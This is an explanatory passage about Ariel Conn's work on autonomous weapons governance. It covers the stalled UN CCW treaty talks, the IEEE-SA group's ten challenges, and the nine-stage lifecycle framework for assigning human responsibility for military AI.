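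Docherty's counterexample was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before armies had put them into wide use and which she said had been very successful. So a ban doesn't always need victims first. But an army gives up little by forgoing blinding lasers, because it has many other ways to disable an enemy. It would give up much more by forgoing drones that pick their own targets, because they can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. By Scharre's test, which weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers.

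Militaries sometimes reject autonomy for their own reasons. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern over the sea and attack a ship it found. The navy never fired it in combat and later withdrew it. Scharre guessed that officers didn't trust it to find the right ship and didn't want to waste an expensive missile. He pointed out that a drone that can fly home removes the worry about waste, so this kind of restraint may not last.

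Scharre thought campaigners were wrong to start by asking for a treaty, because many governments opposed it before they knew what would be in it. He would have started with what humans should decide in war and left for later whether to make the answer legally binding. His approach is sensible, but the talks were already moving that way. Wareham said that virtually every government that had spoken accepted the need for some human control. The governments still couldn't agree on a binding treaty.

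### Where the UN talks stand

At a CCW review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to spend up to two more years developing new rules for autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused even the word "negotiate", so the final text commits governments to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Some observers now want governments to consider talks outside the CCW. Supporters of the nuclear ban did this through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Such talks would probably produce a treaty, but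 the United States, Russia and Israel could refuse to join it.

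## What has she worked on since leaving the institute?

Since leaving the Future of Life Institute, Conn has worked mainly on military AI at the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE-SA), the part of the engineers' organisation IEEE that writes standards. She had earlier presented the case for a treaty at the UN. Her work now covers what planners, engineers, buyers, testers and commanders should each be responsible for, which they can act on without waiting for governments to agree.

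### The ten challenges

In 2020, IEEE-SA brought together a group of experts on autonomous weapons. In May 2021 they published *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems*, with E. Bloch as the first-named author. HCSS lists the paper as a publication of the Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI for Defense Systems, which Conn leads with co-chair Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark, who studies how new weapons change international norms. IEEE SA's web page for *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) credits the framework to "a predecessor independent group", so the present group probably grew out of the 2020 one.

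The 2021 publication divides the subject into ten challenges. *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021) describes these as a rough sequence. Engineers and lawyers first need clear technical definitions. They can then spell out specific legal obligations and use those to write guidelines for designing, testing, operating and verifying the weapons.

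That order makes sense. Suppose a government wants to require that operators be able to predict what a weapon will attack. An engineer has to ask whether they must predict the exact vehicle, the type of vehicle, or only the area, and how often they may be wrong. Until someone answers, nobody can test whether a weapon complies.

Miracchi and her co-authors, a philosopher, a political scientist and an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted roboticists to respond as a profession. They planned a workshop at a large robotics conference in Philadelphia in May 2022 to start groups that would draft ethical guidelines for the designers and users of military robots. They thought a position that the whole profession had debated and adopted would count for more than appeals from "ad hoc groups". They cited FLI's 2015 open letter, which Conn had presented to the UN, as one such appeal. They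 were probably right, but roboticists include both weapons engineers and people who have sworn never to build weapons, so agreeing on anything specific will be hard.

In late 2022 Conn presented the ten challenges in a series for *IEEE Spectrum*, the organisation's magazine, and asked readers questions about each one. The group hoped that engineers who build other autonomous machines would have useful experience to share, because they face many of the same problems. She asked, for example, whether people can trust an autonomous weapon to do what they expect.

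### Trusting the weapon

A drone that hunts tanks by itself might recognise 99 percent of the tanks it sees and mistake 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it searches a valley with 10 tanks and no civilian traffic, everything it attacks will be a tank. If the same software searches a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will pick out about 10 of each, so about half of its targets will be civilian.

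So an operator can't decide whether to trust the drone from an accuracy figure alone. The operator also needs to know where its designers expected people to use it, and whether the destination is similar.

Testing helps, but ruling out rare mistakes takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that the drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank, testers would have to show it about 300 civilian vehicles without an error. For one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. The result also holds only if the vehicles in the test resemble those in the war, and an enemy with tanks to hide will try to prevent that. A software update can also make the old results worthless.

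The drone can also correctly identify a vehicle and still do the wrong thing, such as attacking a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

### The lifecycle approach

By the time an operator launches the drone, other people have decided what data to train it on, where it may fly and how many mistakes are acceptable. The lifecycle approach assigns human responsibility at every stage of a weapon system, from design to retirement.

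Governments in the CCW talks had already agreed in 2019 that they should consider human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle, but they didn't work out what that meant in practice. The framework from Conn's group, which IEEE SA published in October 2024, is much more detailed. IEEE SA describes it as a way to identify the technical questions that people must settle to meet legal requirements, and to determine who is responsible for what. It is a white paper, not a standard, so manufacturers can't be certified against it.

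The framework has nine stages. Bode's research team used them to organise the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of good practices. Conn was a member of the team in a personal capacity. These are the stages, with some of the practices that the team recommends for each:

1. Before system development: political and military leaders decide what the system is for, where people may use it and how much risk to accept. They also ask whether they should use it at all.
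2. Research and development: engineers record the gaps and biases in the training data. They design a display that shows users when the system is going wrong.
3. Procurement and acquisition: buyers check that the system respects the limits set at the start, and ask its future users how much they need to be able to intervene.
4. Testing and evaluation: testers try the system in varied scenarios, with help from lawyers, ethicists and operators. Independent auditors check it, so that nobody has to rely on the seller's claims.
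5. Education, training and human-system integration: operators learn to question what the system tells them, and how people tend to behave around AI.
6. Political and strategic considerations: leaders learn what the system can't do and consider whether using it could escalate a conflict.
7. Operational-level command and control: commanders keep the system, as far as possible, to the circumstances that its planners had in mind.
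8. Tactical employment: the people who use the system in a particular attack observe the same limits, watch for faults and keep a log.
9. Review, reuse or retirement: reviewers compare what happened with the original risk assessment. They decide whether to keep, pause, update or scrap the system, and tell its developers what they found.

The stages can overlap, and people sometimes have to go back. An update during a war, for example, means more testing.

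At stage 1, leaders could limit the tank-hunting drone to areas without civilian traffic. At stage 4, testers could show it plenty of buses, and at stage 7, a commander could refuse to send it over the road. If it hit a bus anyway, reviewers could find out which of these safeguards had failed.

The AutoPractices Project also recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher. This might mean cross-checking the system's output, slowing the process down, or giving people a way to override the system or switch it off. A less obvious risk is that people lose the skills they need to intervene. An officer who has let software find every target for five years may no longer be good at noticing when it is wrong.

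The team gathered these practices from 49 people through surveys, interviews and workshops, so the toolkit is based on expert advice rather than measurements of which practices prevent mistakes. Most of the participants' answers concerned the early stages, which the team took as a sign that those stages are important. This is weak support for Conn's approach, because the project started from her group's model of the lifecycle.

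In *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, a paper from October 2025, Conn and Bode argue for looking at the early stages of military AI systems. They say the debate has mostly been about the point of use, where people imagine that a system has already done something bad and ask, "what happens next?" They think this may suit conventional weapons, because the person who uses one clearly controls it and is therefore accountable for it.

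They are right that AI makes this harder. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly what the bullet will do. If the drone destroys a bus because nobody tested it on buses, punishing only the operator would be unfair, and the next operator's drone would make the same mistake.

But shared responsibility can let everyone escape blame. The operator blames the testers, the testers blame the buyers for rushing them, and the buyers blame the minister who set the deadline. The best protection is a record of who decided what, and the AutoPractices Project recommends records at several stages. But a record only helps if somebody with the power to punish reads it, and armies keep many of their records secret. The project also distinguishes its practices from legal obligations, so a defence ministry that ignores them may not be breaking the law.

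### How this compares with a ban

In 2018 Conn said that she personally supported a ban on autonomous weapons. She is not known to have repeated or withdrawn that statement since. Her work on the lifecycle approach doesn't show that she changed her mind, since someone can want a ban and also want existing military AI to be safer.

The two approaches depend on different people. The pledge that Conn promoted on the Future of Life Institute podcast was based on the principle that "the final decision to take a life should remain a human responsibility". For a ban based on that principle to work, governments have to agree on what to prohibit, obey the prohibition and find a way to check on each other. For the lifecycle approach to work, defence ministries and their suppliers have to change how they plan, buy and test weapons. A country can make those changes on its own, but nobody can force it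 to.

A government could in principle join a treaty against weapons that nobody properly controls and use the lifecycle approach for the military AI that the treaty still allowed, which would be a lot. The AutoPractices Project also covers decision-support systems, which analyse data and may recommend courses of action to a human. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect these systems, because a human still approves the attack. Yet an officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target on a computer's list may have little more control than one who launches an autonomous drone.

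If governments took it seriously, the lifecycle approach might even rule out some of the weapons that campaigners want to ban. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), an article on the international-law website Opinio Juris, makes "should we use this system" the first question, ahead of how to use it responsibly. An honest answer would sometimes be no. For instance, no one can override a drone that keeps hunting after the enemy has jammed its radio link, so its planners would have to restrict it very tightly in advance or give it up. But the leaders who answer that first question are the ones who want the weapon, and its ability to work without a radio link is one of its main attractions.

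The approaches differ most over people with bad intentions. The AutoPractices Project assumes that the people involved are trying to act humanely and within the law, while Bonnie Docherty's case for a ban starts from people who ignore the law. Good testing and training won't stop them, and could give them a more reliable weapon. A treaty wouldn't bind them either, but it could make the weapons harder to buy if the main manufacturing countries joined.

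Technical guidance could also make autonomous weapons easier to accept. A government that opposes a treaty can cite its careful testing and training as proof that it doesn't need one. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already complained in 2018 that some governments counted good programming and a legal review as human control, and the lifecycle approach gives them more steps they can describe that way.

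The AutoPractices Project recognises a related danger, that some current practices seem to be unintentionally getting people used to a weaker human role in decisions about force. It cites earlier research by Bode and Tom Watts on air-defence systems and on loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack. That research is about weapons that armies already have, so it doesn't show that guidance has the same effect. But guidance could have a similar effect if governments came to treat a completed checklist as enough.

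The project replies that good practices can also raise the standard. It defines human agency as the capacity to do three things:

- understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context;
- deliberate and choose a suitable action in time;
- act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

A person needs all three. Someone who presses a button without understanding, as Moyes described to Conn, lacks the first, however careful the programmers were. This is a good answer to the claim that programming alone amounts to human control. It is less reassuring about governments, which can adopt the practices they find convenient and leave out the definition.

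### Other organisations and writing

Conn has also founded or helped found at least three organisations. She is founder and president of Mag10 Media & Consulting, which, according to Doha Debates, helps organisations communicate and advocate for science and technology. GESDA calls it Mag10 Consulting and says it is a nonprofit. GESDA also lists her as cofounder and president of TANGO Futures, but doesn't explain what that organisation does.

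The third is Global Shield, a nonprofit that works with governments to reduce global catastrophic risk. HCSS mentions it in a list of experts written before autumn 2024, so it existed by then. HCSS also says she has worked with ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, but doesn't date or describe that work.

Conn was on the annual "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list in 2023. Her 2025 paper with Bode gives her affiliation as the University of Colorado, Boulder, which doesn't appear in her older biographies. The affiliation alone doesn't show whether she was a researcher, teacher or student there.

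She took part in a Doha Debates programme called "Can technology unlock world peace?" The organisers' page about her gives neither the date nor her side of the argument.

GESDA says *The Guardian*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *The Huffington Post* and *Metro* have published her work. It gives no titles or dates, so some of these articles may date from her years at FLI.

By autumn 2024 Conn had also become an expert adviser to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). On joining, she said that discussions of responsible AI too often leave out its most challenging use, in the military. The commission published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, after two rounds of comments that year. Conn is on the list of advisers, but that doesn't show which parts she influenced or whether she agreed with all of the guidance.

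One of her fellow advisers, a pacifist, says they will always argue for a total ban on military AI but consider one improbable, so they want to help develop safeguards in the meantime. HCSS prints this statement under three different names, so it isn't clear who wrote it. Conn's own statement doesn't mention a ban.
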